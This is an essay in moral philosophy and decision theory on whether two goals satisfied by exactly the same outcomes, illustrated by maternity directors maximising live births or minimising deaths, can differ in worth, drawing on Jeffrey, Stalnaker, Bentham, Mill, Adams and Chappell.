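# Can two goals with the same outcomes differ in moral worth?

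## What it means for two goals to have the same outcomes

Two goals are coextensive when exactly the same outcomes satisfy them. An outcome is a complete way things could turn out, in every respect that matters to the choice. Philosophers disagree about whether one of two coextensive goals can still be better than the other, or more acceptable to pursue. The dispute is mostly about ethics, but parts of it depend on decision theory (the study of rational choice) and on the metaphysical question of when two apparent things are really one.

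A hypothetical maternity service looks after 1,000 pregnancies a year. Each involves one child and ends either in a live birth or in a death before or at birth. If b is the number of live births and d is the number of deaths, then b + d = 1,000. One director wants to maximise b, and another wants to minimise d. Both would rank a year with 994 live births and 6 deaths above a year with 990 live births and 10 deaths, and both would rank a year with 985 live births and 15 deaths last.

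They would do so for any results the service could have. Let x and y be two of them. Since d = 1,000 − b in every case,

b(x) > b(y) exactly when 1,000 − d(x) > 1,000 − d(y), which is to say exactly when d(x) < d(y).

So x has more births than y if and only if x has fewer deaths, and results that tie on births also tie on deaths. This follows by subtraction, but it assumes that the number of pregnancies is fixed and that each one ends in either a birth or a death. If the number of pregnancies could change, a result with more births might also have more deaths, and the directors could disagree. If the service could transfer difficult cases to another hospital and leave them out of both counts, a director could lower d without raising b.

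### A goal as a set, a ranking or a utility function

People use the word "goal" for at least three different things, and the test for whether two goals coincide changes with the definition.

On the simplest definition, a goal is the set of outcomes that satisfy it. "At least 990 live births" is the set of outcomes in which b is 990 or more, and "at most 10 deaths" is the set in which d is 10 or less. With the total fixed, these sets have the same members. The definition parallels a well-known treatment of meaning, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), on which a proposition is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. Sets with the same members are one set, so on this definition two goals with the same outcomes are one goal under two names. Anyone who thinks they differ in worth must therefore think that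 there is more to a goal than the outcomes that satisfy it.

Defining a goal as a set of outcomes works well for goals that a person either meets or misses, but badly for goals like "maximise births". If that goal is the set of outcomes with 1,000 births, then 999 births and no births both count as failures, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on utility theory, illustrates the problem with drinks. An agent whose only goal is coffee has no basis for choosing when there is no coffee, or when it would take half an hour. An agent who ranks coffee above orange juice and orange juice above tea knows what to have instead.

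So it is better to treat a "maximise" goal as a ranking of outcomes. Decision theorists usually require a ranking to be complete, so that for any two outcomes one is at least as good as the other, and transitive, so that if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses a simple model of choice in which agents rank the alternatives, constraints remove some of them, and the agents choose whichever remaining alternative ranks highest. Two "maximise" goals are coextensive when they rank all the outcomes in the same order, including ties.

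Two goals that share a favourite outcome can still lead to different outcomes. Suppose a third director wants no deaths and regards every other result as equally bad. All three directors like 1,000 births best, but if that were impossible, the third might choose 500 births where the others would choose 990. Goals that rank all outcomes identically lead to the same choices whichever outcomes are unavailable. If two rankings differ, they differ over at least one pair of outcomes, and a choice between those two would reveal the difference.

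The third definition uses a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. If the numbers are used only to rank outcomes, any change that preserves the order leaves them as good a representation as before. For example, a director who scores results by b and one who scores them by b² rank the results in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this ordinal utility.

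Ranking the outcomes is not enough when a choice involves risk. The same article explains why with the example of someone choosing a holiday, who ranks Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the person a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the two. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. In general, two such utility functions u and u′ represent the same preferences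 when u′ = ku + c, for some positive number k and some number c.

"Maximise births" and "minimise deaths" pass this stricter test. Minimising d is the same as maximising −d, and −d = b − 1,000, which is the formula with k = 1 and c = −1,000. The directors will therefore agree about gambles as well as sure results, because a policy's expected number of births is always 1,000 minus its expected number of deaths.

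Two goals that rank every sure result alike can still rank gambles differently. Suppose one policy guarantees 950 births and another has an even chance of 900 or 1,000. Both average 950 births and 50 deaths, so both directors are indifferent, and with these plain counts they agree about every other gamble too. Now suppose one director maximises the average of b² and the other minimises the average of d². They still rank every sure result alike. But the average of b² is 902,500 for the safe policy and 905,000 for the gamble, so the first director takes the gamble. The average of d² is 2,500 for the safe policy and 5,000 for the gamble, so the second refuses it. A claim that two goals rank everything alike is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether gambles are included.

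The plain counts put zero in different places, but this is not a difference in the utility function. Scoring by b gives 0 to the worst possible result and more to every other result, while scoring by −d gives 0 to the best possible result and less to every other. The choice of zero point is arbitrary, so it doesn't show that one goal is to bring about something good and the other is to avert something bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, utilities of this kind have meaning only relative to the utilities of other options, and without further assumptions an option has no absolute utility. If the directors do differ morally over gains and losses, the difference must come from something other than these numbers.

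### Coinciding in fact, within a range, and necessarily

Coextension comes in grades, and the grade affects how hard it is to explain a difference in worth.

At the weakest grade, two goals have the same outcomes in fact but could have had different ones. Philosophers' usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in its article on properties, is having a heart and having kidneys. Suppose every creature with a heart also has kidneys. Then a charity that aims to treat all sick animals with hearts and a charity that aims to treat all sick animals with kidneys will have the same patients. But an animal with a heart and no kidneys is possible, and only the first charity would have a reason to treat it.

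Two goals are coextensive within a range when they coincide over all the outcomes now available, but not over all possible ones. The directors in the births and deaths example have such goals, because they agree about everything that could happen to these 1,000 pregnancies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), logicians assume that every preference relation ranges over a specified set of items, because its structure would otherwise be indeterminate. So the question of whether two goals rank outcomes the same way has no answer until we specify which outcomes we mean.

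Two goals are necessarily coextensive when, in every possible situation, the same outcomes would satisfy both. For example, a closed figure with straight sides must have three sides if it has three angles, and vice versa. If a teacher asks one child to draw such a figure with three angles and another child to draw one with three sides, any drawing that satisfies one request will also satisfy the other.

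The maternity example moves up to this grade if the directors look at shares instead of counts, so that one maximises b/(b + d) and the other minimises d/(b + d). The two shares add up to 1 however many pregnancies there are. If "death" by definition covers every ending other than a live birth, the two goals have the same outcomes in every possible world with any pregnancies.

Someone who thinks it better to care about animals with hearts than about animals with kidneys can describe a case in which the choice would matter. If two goals are necessarily coextensive, no such case is possible. Anyone who still sees a difference in worth must hold that moral terms are hyperintensional, meaning that they can apply differently to two necessarily equivalent things, and philosophers dispute this.

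None of these grades depends on what the people who hold the goals believe. If a director didn't know that the total is fixed and thought that births and deaths vary independently, the goals would still coincide. The director's ignorance could change how one should judge the director.

### Ends and means

A person can pursue a goal for its own sake or for the sake of something else. David Hume gives an example in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry* into morals. A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. He might instead answer the second question by saying that he needs health for his work, and wants the work for the money and the money for the pleasure it buys. Either way the questions come to an end, since in Hume's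 view reasons cannot go back forever and "something must be desirable on its own account". Aristotle had the same thought much earlier. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, bridle-making serves horsemanship and horsemanship serves war, and the higher end is always more desired because people pursue the lower ones for its sake.

A thing's terminal value is the value it has for its own sake. Many philosophers call this final value, and many others call it intrinsic value, although some use "intrinsic" only for value that depends solely on a thing's internal features. A thing's instrumental value is the value it has because of what it brings about. In Hume's first chain, exercise and health have instrumental value, and freedom from pain has terminal value.

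Hume's questions concern what a man wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) applies the same questions to what is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. At some point the answer to "What's good about that?" is that it just is. Someone can want a thing for its own sake even if it has no value for its own sake, as a miser wants money. So an argument that the director holds a goal as an end does not establish that the goal has terminal value, or vice versa, because the first claim is about the director's mind and the second is about value.

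Ordinary language blurs the line between ends and means. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, remarks that English has the same verb, "want", for wanting to save a sister's life and wanting to give her penicillin. To keep the two apart he sets out a bare model of a decision maker. It has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. The sister has pneumonia. That she lives has utility 1, and that she dies has utility 0. With penicillin her chance of living is 0.9, and without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes, of the outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action:

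EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A).

Giving penicillin has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has one of 0.3, so the decision maker gives the penicillin.

In this model, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and Yudkowsky treats confusing the two as a plain error, like a type mismatch in a computer program. Terminal values are in the utility function. Instrumental values appear only when the model includes intermediate steps between actions and outcomes. If some intermediate state B tends to lead to a valued state C however B comes about, a planner can save effort by aiming at B. The value of B depends entirely on beliefs about what follows from it. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, even though the sister's life mattered to them as much as before. Yudkowsky regards instrumental value as a planning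 convenience, to be dropped wherever the usual link between B and C fails. For example, a person who wants to get into a car to buy chocolate would not tear off the door with a steam shovel.

Outcomes in the model also need to be complete. Suppose that saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. One would then let her die, but that wouldn't mean her life had only instrumental value. Yudkowsky therefore counts "she recovers and the Earth is then destroyed" as a single outcome with its own utility.

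Either director at the maternity service might hold their goal as an end or as a means. One might want more births because the region is short of children, and the other might want fewer deaths because bereavement harms parents. Because the total is fixed, any action that adds four births also removes four deaths, so any action that serves one goal serves the other. In terms of expected consequences, whatever makes more births useful makes fewer deaths equally useful.

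But fewer deaths among the 1,000 and more births are the same set of events under two descriptions, so neither goal is a means to the other in the way that penicillin is a means to recovery. Penicillin comes first and causes the recovery. A director can sensibly say "I want fewer deaths because I want more births", but the "because" is not causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this, since it counts a thing as derivatively good when its goodness comes from something else to which it is "related in some way", and causing is only one such relation.

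Yudkowsky's model assigns utility to whole outcomes, which is an important limitation when comparing coextensive goals. The function gives a number to an outcome with 990 births and 10 deaths, but it doesn't record which features of the outcome account for that number. If one director prizes each child who lives and another dreads each child who dies, the same function will describe both. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the two directors have the same terminal values. They do if a utility function is a full account of what a person values, but they may well not if "for its own sake" picks out a particular feature of an outcome.

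### What can be better or worse

Suppose the two directors, in charge in different years, each hire the same extra night midwife at the same salary, and each time this saves four children's lives. We could compare several things about the two cases.

One thing we can assess is the content of a goal, which is the state of affairs that someone with the goal is trying to bring about. We assess the content by asking, for example, how good it would be if there were more live births or fewer deaths.

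Having the goal, as distinct from its content, is a state of the director's mind, and it can have a worth that the content lacks. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives an extreme case in which an evil demon threatens you with severe suffering unless you value him for his own sake. You then have a reason to value him even though he is not good. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, because the reason comes from the benefit of having the attitude and not from any merit in its object. Similarly, a director who thinks about deaths all day might check the equipment more often, or might burn out within two years. Either effect would bear on whether it is good to have that goal, but not on whether deaths are the right thing to care about.

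We can ask whether hiring the midwife was permissible and how much credit the director deserves for it. Philosophers call the credit an agent deserves for doing the right thing the action's "moral worth." The worth of a goal is a broader notion, which is how good or acceptable it is to have or pursue the goal. Two acts can be equally permissible but differ in moral worth, as when one director hires the midwife out of concern for the patients and another does so for a bonus.

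Finally, we can judge the person. Hume compares Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was, with Nero, who knowingly had his mother killed. Each caused a parent's death, but we detest only Nero. Hume uses the contrast, which depends on what each man knew, to separate mistakes of fact from moral failings. The directors are a harder case because they may know all the same facts and do all the same things. If one of them is the better person, the explanation has to lie in what they care about.

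A position on goals with the same outcomes usually addresses only some of these four things. A philosopher who thinks that equal outcomes make the contents of the two goals equally good can still admire one director more. Another may argue that an agent's intention affects which acts are permissible, but even if that argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether live births are a better thing to want than the absence of deaths.

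## The view that goals with the same outcomes have the same worth

Consequentialists hold that the worth of anything people do or aim at depends only on its outcomes. If they are right, neither director at the maternity service has the better goal, because any change that counts as progress for one counts as exactly as much progress for the other. People may still feel that it is more humane to want births, or more serious to dread deaths. A consequentialist will attribute those feelings to the effects of thinking in one way or the other, and will deny that they reveal a difference between the goals themselves.

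### Desirability as an average over outcomes

The formal argument for this view comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) contains one of the two best-known versions of expected utility theory. The other, by Leonard Savage, distinguishes acts, states of the world and outcomes. Jeffrey treats them all as propositions, so a single measure of desirability applies to "I hire a midwife", "it snows in January" and "there are at least 990 live births". This suits goals, because a goal is something a person wants to be true.

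In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways in which p could be true. Each way counts in proportion to its probability if p is true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

The ways p₁, p₂ and so on must exclude one another and together cover every way p can be true. One can divide them as finely as one likes, down to single possible worlds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that a maximally specific proposition can be true in only one way, so its desirability doesn't depend on the probabilities of different ways. The desirability of any less specific proposition is an average over worlds.

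Suppose the maternity service has a 0.5 chance of 994 live births next year, a 0.3 chance of 990 and a 0.2 chance of 985, and that the desirability of each result is simply the number of births. "At least 990 live births" covers the two better results, which together have a probability of 0.8. If it is true, the chance of 994 is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the chance of 990 is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. So its desirability is

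994 × 0.625 + 990 × 0.375 = 992.5.

"At most 10 deaths" covers the same two results with the same probabilities, so its desirability is also 992.5. The calculation gives the same desirability to any two propositions that are true in the same worlds, however they are worded. Many decision theorists also regard it as irrational to value one option differently under two descriptions.

In some worlds, only one of the two propositions is true. If the service transferred 10 difficult cases to another hospital and had 985 births and 5 deaths among the rest, there would be at most 10 deaths but fewer than 990 births. The desirabilities still match in the example because the directors give that possibility a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the average. A director who thought transfers had a 5% chance might find one proposition more desirable than the other. Jeffrey's argument therefore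 applies whatever people believe when goals are necessarily coextensive, but when goals coincide only within a range, it applies only to people who are sure that the outcomes will stay within it.

Jeffrey's theory is about rational desire, so it doesn't by itself support a conclusion about moral worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that "desirability" means desirability according to the agent, and that this kind of decision theory leaves open which desires are appropriate. A consequentialist can apply the formula to moral worth by replacing how much the agent likes each world with how good that world is. The formula then gives the average goodness of the worlds in which a goal succeeds, and coextensive goals again receive equal values.

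But this argument assumes that value belongs to whole worlds and that goals get their value only from the worlds that satisfy them. Someone who thinks it better to care about children living than about deaths not happening will reject that assumption and say that the formula leaves out what is in dispute. The argument shows that the view is consistent and that anyone who accepts its starting point must accept the rest, but it isn't an independent reason to accept the starting point.

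### Agreement about risk and cost

The directors also agree about every gamble, because a policy's expected births are always 1,000 minus its expected deaths. In a theorem published in 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that the preferences fix this function except for its unit and its zero point. Continuity means roughly that no result is so bad that a person would refuse even the tiniest risk of it to gain some improvement. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery with A as a prize to the same lottery with B in its place. Since b and −d differ only in their zero point, they represent the same preferences, so it would be misleading to describe the directors as having two sets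 of preferences that happen to agree.

The directors would also make the same trade-offs. Suppose each also cares about cost and would spend up to £200,000 to turn one death into a live birth. If m is the money spent in pounds, the births director maximises b − m/200,000 and the deaths director maximises −d − m/200,000. The two quantities still differ by exactly 1,000 in every case, so the directors would hire the same midwives and refuse the same overpriced equipment.

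In real life, someone who talks about preventing deaths might well be willing to pay more than someone who talks about increasing births, or might be more cautious. Once outcomes include money and risk, the two people rank some of them differently, so their goals are no longer coextensive. I think this explains much of the feeling that such goals differ in worth. People who hear the two descriptions imagine two directors with different priorities and judge those priorities.

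Utilities of this kind cannot capture how good or bad a person finds the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people can share every preference, including preferences over lotteries, while one of them finds some options excellent and others torture, and the other finds no option very good. The births director might see a year with 994 births as a triumph, while the deaths director might see it as six tragedies. A consequentialist can accept that the directors would feel differently about the year, and that their feelings matter insofar as it is better to be happy than miserable. The directors would still make the same choices in every situation the service could face.

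### One desire or two

Jeffrey's formula concerns the value of what the directors want. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker argues that, for some pairs of goals, there is only one desire. In *Possible Worlds* (1976), he defends the thesis that necessarily equivalent propositions are identical. He says this follows from the common assumption that attitudes like belief and desire are dispositions that show up in rational behaviour.

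Stalnaker develops this in *Inquiry* (1984), which Jason Stanley quotes at length in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. On Stalnaker's account, a person who desires that p is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make p true if their beliefs were correct. In one version of the maternity example, one director wants the highest possible share of pregnancies to end in a live birth, and the other wants the lowest possible share to end in a death. No action in any possible situation would serve one of these desires and not the other, so the directors have the same dispositions. If a desire is nothing more than such a disposition, they have the same desire and represent it to themselves in different words. Stalnaker thinks that desires must distinguish between possibilities in order to explain action, but don't have to represent those possibilities in any particular way.

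If this is right, asking which desire is better makes no more sense than asking whether it is better to be 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. But the argument covers only goals that would have the same outcomes in every possible situation. The directors who care about plain counts would act differently if the number of pregnancies could change, so by Stalnaker's test the two desires are distinct, even if nothing that can happen this year would reveal the difference.

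The assumption that desires are dispositions to act is the basis of the most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). The theory has trouble with some cases, such as a person's apparent wish never to have been born, which no action could bring about. Other philosophers have therefore proposed different theories. On one, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. On another, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested, a person who desires something finds that their attention keeps returning to considerations in its favour. If either theory is correct, a director who is delighted by births and a director who cannot stop thinking about deaths may have different desires, even though they would always do the same things. The view that their goals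 have the same worth would then lose its shortest argument, but it doesn't depend on Stalnaker, because a consequentialist could concede that the desires differ and still say that they are equally good.

Stalnaker admits that his thesis also has some very odd consequences. All mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so the thesis implies that there is only one mathematical truth. Stanley points out that everyone would then know all of mathematics, since everyone knows that 0 = 0. The same difficulty arises for desire. A child who wants to draw a figure with three straight sides, but hasn't noticed that it will have three angles, may turn down a stencil labelled "three angles" that another child would grab. Stalnaker's general strategy is to explain such ignorance as ignorance about what words express, and to deny that the child lacks any information about the figures. Stanley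 is not persuaded by this treatment of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists hoping and fearing, which are closely related to wanting, among the attitudes that seem to distinguish between necessarily equivalent things.

The words people use for a goal also may not specify exactly which outcomes would satisfy it. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue against the common assumption among philosophers that if someone wants p, they have a desire that is satisfied in exactly the worlds where p is true. In their example, Millie is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but the only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. They argue that Millie does want to drink milk. But people are disposed to satisfy their desires, and she is not disposed to drink this milk, so it must be that only some ways of drinking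 milk would satisfy her desire.

A director who says "I want more live births" may not want them if achieving them causes serious injuries to mothers, while a director who says "I want fewer deaths" may have no such reservation. Their statements would be equivalent in the maternity example, but their desires would differ. Consequentialists should therefore apply their claim to the outcomes that would satisfy each person, and be cautious about inferring from equivalent statements that two people want the same thing.

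### Goals held as means

The case for equal worth is much stronger when people hold the goals only as means. Suppose that a rural council cares about births because it wants to keep the local school open. After a year with 994 births the school has a 0.9 chance of staying open, and after a year with 990 births it has a 0.5 chance. With the probabilities used above, the chance that the school survives if there are at least 990 births is

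0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75.

The chance that it survives if there are at most 10 deaths is also 0.75, because both conditions cover the same two results. The calculation would work the same way for any other further end, such as sparing parents from bereavement or getting the service through an inspection.

Non-consequentialists can accept this too. Someone could believe that births and the absence of deaths have quite different value in themselves, and still agree that they are equally useful for keeping a school open. The value of a means depends entirely on what it leads to, and both lead to the same things.

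However, aiming at fewer deaths is distinct from having fewer deaths, and the aim can have effects of its own. If the council puts "No avoidable deaths" on the wall of the maternity ward, the staff may behave differently than they would under a sign reading "Every birth a live birth". Choosing one sign over the other would then have different consequences, so a consequentialist can strongly prefer one. Most defenders of the view would look to these effects to explain any remaining difference between the goals.

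### Utilitarians on motives

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded classical utilitarianism, took this approach to motives in general. Utilitarians are consequentialists who count only happiness and suffering. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham describes a motive as just pleasure or pain "operating in a certain manner". He thinks that only pleasure and freedom from pain are good in themselves, and that only pain is bad in itself. He concludes that no sort of motive is bad in itself. This follows if pain motivates people only as something to escape, because people are then always moved by the prospect of something good.

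Bentham also noticed that this is harder to see because people give one motive several names. The desire for pleasures of the senses has a neutral name, "physical desire", and a bad name, "sensuality", but no good name. Colleagues could easily do the same with the directors, admiring one for cherishing life and complaining that the other is obsessed with death, when their motives differ only in name.

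Bentham still thought motives were important. He begins his chapter on them by saying that acts of every kind tend to have different effects depending on the motive behind them. So a utilitarian has reason to care about motives because of their effects.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a person's motive makes no difference to whether an action is moral, though it makes a great difference to "the worth of the agent". Someone who saves a drowning man does the right thing, he wrote, whether out of duty or in the hope of a reward. Mill estimated that ninety-nine hundredths of what people do comes from motives other than duty, and he saw nothing wrong with this as long as duty doesn't condemn the action. He also didn't expect people to think about the good of the whole world, since most good actions are meant to benefit particular individuals. So a director who thinks only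 of the family in the next room isn't failing by utilitarian standards.

Mill's remark about the worth of the agent may concede that one director can be better than the other, depending on what makes an agent worthy. If it is a tendency to do useful things, then two directors who would choose alike in every possible situation are equally worthy, and the remark is consistent with the view that goals with the same outcomes have the same worth. If Mill meant something in which two such directors could differ, then outcomes can't explain the difference in their worth.

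In "Motive Utilitarianism" (1976), the American philosopher Robert Adams developed a separate theory for assessing motives. It holds that one motive is better than another to the extent that having it is more useful. The most useful motive is not always the desire to do the most useful thing. Adams imagines an art lover called Jack who stays too long in Chartres Cathedral, so he misses dinner and has to drive at night. Jack would have done better to leave earlier, but he would have enjoyed the cathedral much less if he had always been calculating the best time to leave. His love of art is therefore the better motive, even though it leads him to stay too long.

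On Adams's theory, we would choose between the directors' states of mind by asking which director notices faults in the equipment sooner, which is better with grieving parents, and which is likely to resign from exhaustion. The answer could differ from person to person, and it could strongly favour one director. But it would only show a fact about human psychology, that wanting things under one description has better side effects. It would not show that live births are a better thing to want than the absence of deaths.

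### Evidence on approach and avoidance goals

Psychologists have studied a similar contrast. *How to succeed in keeping your New Year's resolution* (Stockholm University, 2022) describes approach goals as starting something or adopting a new habit, and avoidance goals as quitting or avoiding something. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) is one of the largest studies to compare them. The researchers recruited 1,066 members of the Swedish public, mostly women, in the last week of December 2016 and followed them through 2017. Participants wrote their resolutions in their own words, and the researchers classified each person's first resolution as an approach or an avoidance goal. About 65% were approach goals.

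At each follow-up, participants rated how well they were keeping their resolutions on a scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted 70% or more as a success. After a year, 730 people replied. Of those with approach goals, 58.9% were successful, compared with 47.1% of those with avoidance goals. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002), but it is small by the usual standards. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, mostly about academic goals, approach goals also tended to have better results.

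The study does not establish that the wording caused the difference. The researchers randomly assigned the amount of support people received, but people chose their own resolutions, and those who decide to take up running may differ in many ways from those who decide to give up cigarettes. Running may also be easier to keep up than not smoking.

Only one of the three groups, the one that got the most support, received any instruction about wording. The researchers asked people in this group to phrase their goals as approaching something. Their average success score over the year was 52.5, compared with 55.9 for people who got no support and 62.3 for people who got some. They did significantly worse than the group with some support, but not significantly worse than the group with none. This isn't good evidence against approach wording either, since the same group also had to set specific goals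 with deadlines and six interim goals. Oscarsson and colleagues suggest that these requirements may have made failures easier to notice. All the scores were people's own ratings, so it is hard to tell whether this group behaved worse or rated themselves more strictly.

A more basic problem here is that the goals were not coextensive. In Medical Xpress' *How to succeed in keeping your New Year's resolution* (2020), Per Carlbring, one of the researchers, says that someone who wants to stop eating sweets to lose weight would probably do better to resolve to eat fruit several times a day. But a person can eat fruit and sweets on the same day, or neither. If Carlbring's advice works, it does so by replacing one behaviour with another, and he says it would be harder to apply to smoking.

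A proper test would randomly assign people to one of two descriptions of the same target. In a 30-day month, for example, "stay sober on at least 25 days" and "drink on at most 5 days" have the same conditions for success. I would not be surprised if one wording worked better for many people. A consequentialist would then have a reason to recommend that wording, because people who adopted it would drink less. This recommendation would be consistent with the view.

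### Fortunate and fitting motives

It is hard for effects alone to explain everything we might mean by calling one motive better than another. This problem arises in a disagreement between the philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Richard Chappell about what consequentialists should say when someone does the right thing for the right reason.

In *Consequentialism and Moral Worth*, Sharadin (2018) discusses self-effacing forms of consequentialism, according to which people would produce better results if they were not guided by consequentialism. Critics say that these theories cannot explain why acting for the right reason deserves special credit. Sharadin replies that they can explain this in their own way. According to Chappell, Sharadin proposes that the "right reasons" are whatever motives it would be best for a person to have.

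Chappell, in *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction* (2018), thinks this view confuses two questions. One is which motives it would be best for someone to have, and Chappell calls these morally fortunate. The other is which motives reflect an orientation toward the good and so perhaps deserve praise, and he calls these fitting. To show that a motive can be fortunate without being fitting, he imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you acquire and keep the demon's own vicious motives. The demon offers you a pill that will produce them. A good person cares more about the world than about having a pure character, and so takes the pill. After taking it, you want to corrupt the virtuous and make innocent people suffer. These desires are extremely fortunate because they are saving the world, but they are still contemptible.

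Sharadin counts it against the more usual account that it might sometimes oblige us to act unworthily. Chappell answers that this is no objection, because the demon's threat really would oblige us to make ourselves vicious. I find the example convincing. If usefulness were enough to make a motive praiseworthy, a desire to torture people would be praiseworthy whenever someone offered a large enough reward for having it.

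If studies showed that directors who think about deaths run safer wards, we would learn that their motive tends to have good effects, but not whether it is more or less fitting than the other director's. A consequentialist who relies on Bentham or Adams to explain every remaining difference has not answered that second question.

The distinction doesn't show that coextensive goals can differ in how fitting they are. The demon's motives are a poor fit because they favour terrible outcomes, which neither director's motives do. Chappell thinks that consequentialism is compatible with a sensible account of acting for the right reasons, so the distinction is not an objection to consequentialism as such. A defender of equal worth could propose that a motive is fitting to the extent that it ranks outcomes in the order of their actual value. On this proposal, the motives of the person who took the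 pill are a poor fit because they put suffering above happiness, while the two directors' motives are equally fitting because they rank every possible year at the service in the same order.

The proposal fails if a fitting motive must do more than rank outcomes correctly. Suppose a third director enjoys filling in birth certificates, wants to fill in as many as possible, and issues one for every live birth and for nothing else. This director would rank the years at the service in the same order as the other two. Few people would call the love of certificates a fitting response to a child's survival, and the obvious explanation is that it responds to the wrong feature of the outcome.

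## The view that worth depends on what is valued for its own sake

The director who loves filling in birth certificates ranks every year correctly but still seems to care about the wrong thing. Many philosophers would explain this by what the director values for its own sake. Unlike a certificate, a child's life is valuable in itself, so someone who wants certificates as an end is mistaken about what matters, even if the mistake never leads to a worse choice.

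The same reasoning may apply to births and deaths. Suppose one director wants nothing for its own sake except the absence of death. In a year with 994 live births and 6 deaths, this director sees six bad things and nothing good. The 994 children may go on to have friends, work and eighty years of life, but this director sees each life only as one that wasn't lost. The other director sees 994 good things. If lives are good for their own sake, the first director has overlooked nearly everything that was good about the year.

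Utility functions can't represent this disagreement because their zero point is arbitrary, and theories of terminal value need one that isn't. In *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs* (1983), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman discusses a zero point that Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa proposed. They start from the idea that one state of affairs can be intrinsically better than another, where a state of affairs is a way things are or could be, such as someone's being pleased. A state is indifferent if it is neither better nor worse than its negation. It is good if it is better than something indifferent, and bad if it is worse than something indifferent. With a fixed zero, "994 good things" and "six bad things" are competing accounts of the year, and at least one of them is incomplete.

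Many accounts lie between these two. Suppose each birth has a value of 1 and each death a value of −k, where k is zero or more. Since d = 1,000 − b, the value of a year is

b − kd = (1 + k)b − 1,000k.

People with different values of k will therefore rank all years and gambles alike but disagree about which years are good. If k is 0, any year with at least one birth is good. If k is 1, a year is good on balance only if it has more than 500 births. If k is 99, it must have more than 990, so a year with 985 births is bad. Someone who counts only deaths will never think a year is better than neutral.

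The births director is open to a similar criticism. Someone who terminally values only births sees six deaths as the absence of six good things, which is also a mistake if death is bad in itself. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, would say that both directors have the wrong ends, because births and the absence of deaths matter only for the pleasure and pain that come with them. So the view implies that coextensive goals can differ in worth, but we need a theory of what has terminal value to tell which goal is better.

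It also requires an explanation of why a mistake about value makes a goal worse. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) describes one that some philosophers hold. If a thing is good, then wanting, pursuing and taking pleasure in it for its own sake are also good, and moral virtue consists of attitudes like these. On this account, opposing good things, for example by trying to destroy them, is vicious. The deaths director doesn't want to destroy anyone's life, so the charge here is the milder one of indifference to something good.

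### Why goals held as means escape the criticism

Suppose instead that the deaths director wants fewer deaths only because more children will then live. This director values the children's lives for their own sake and has made no mistake about them. Someone who wants fewer deaths in order to earn a bonus may well deserve criticism for wanting the bonus too much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the value of a means adds nothing to the value of the thing it leads to, so the world loses nothing if someone gets that thing in fewer steps. A director who wants fewer deaths as a means can accept this, and would lose nothing if the staff could keep just as many children alive without ever thinking about deaths. Someone who valued the absence of deaths as an end would think the staff had forgotten what their work was for.

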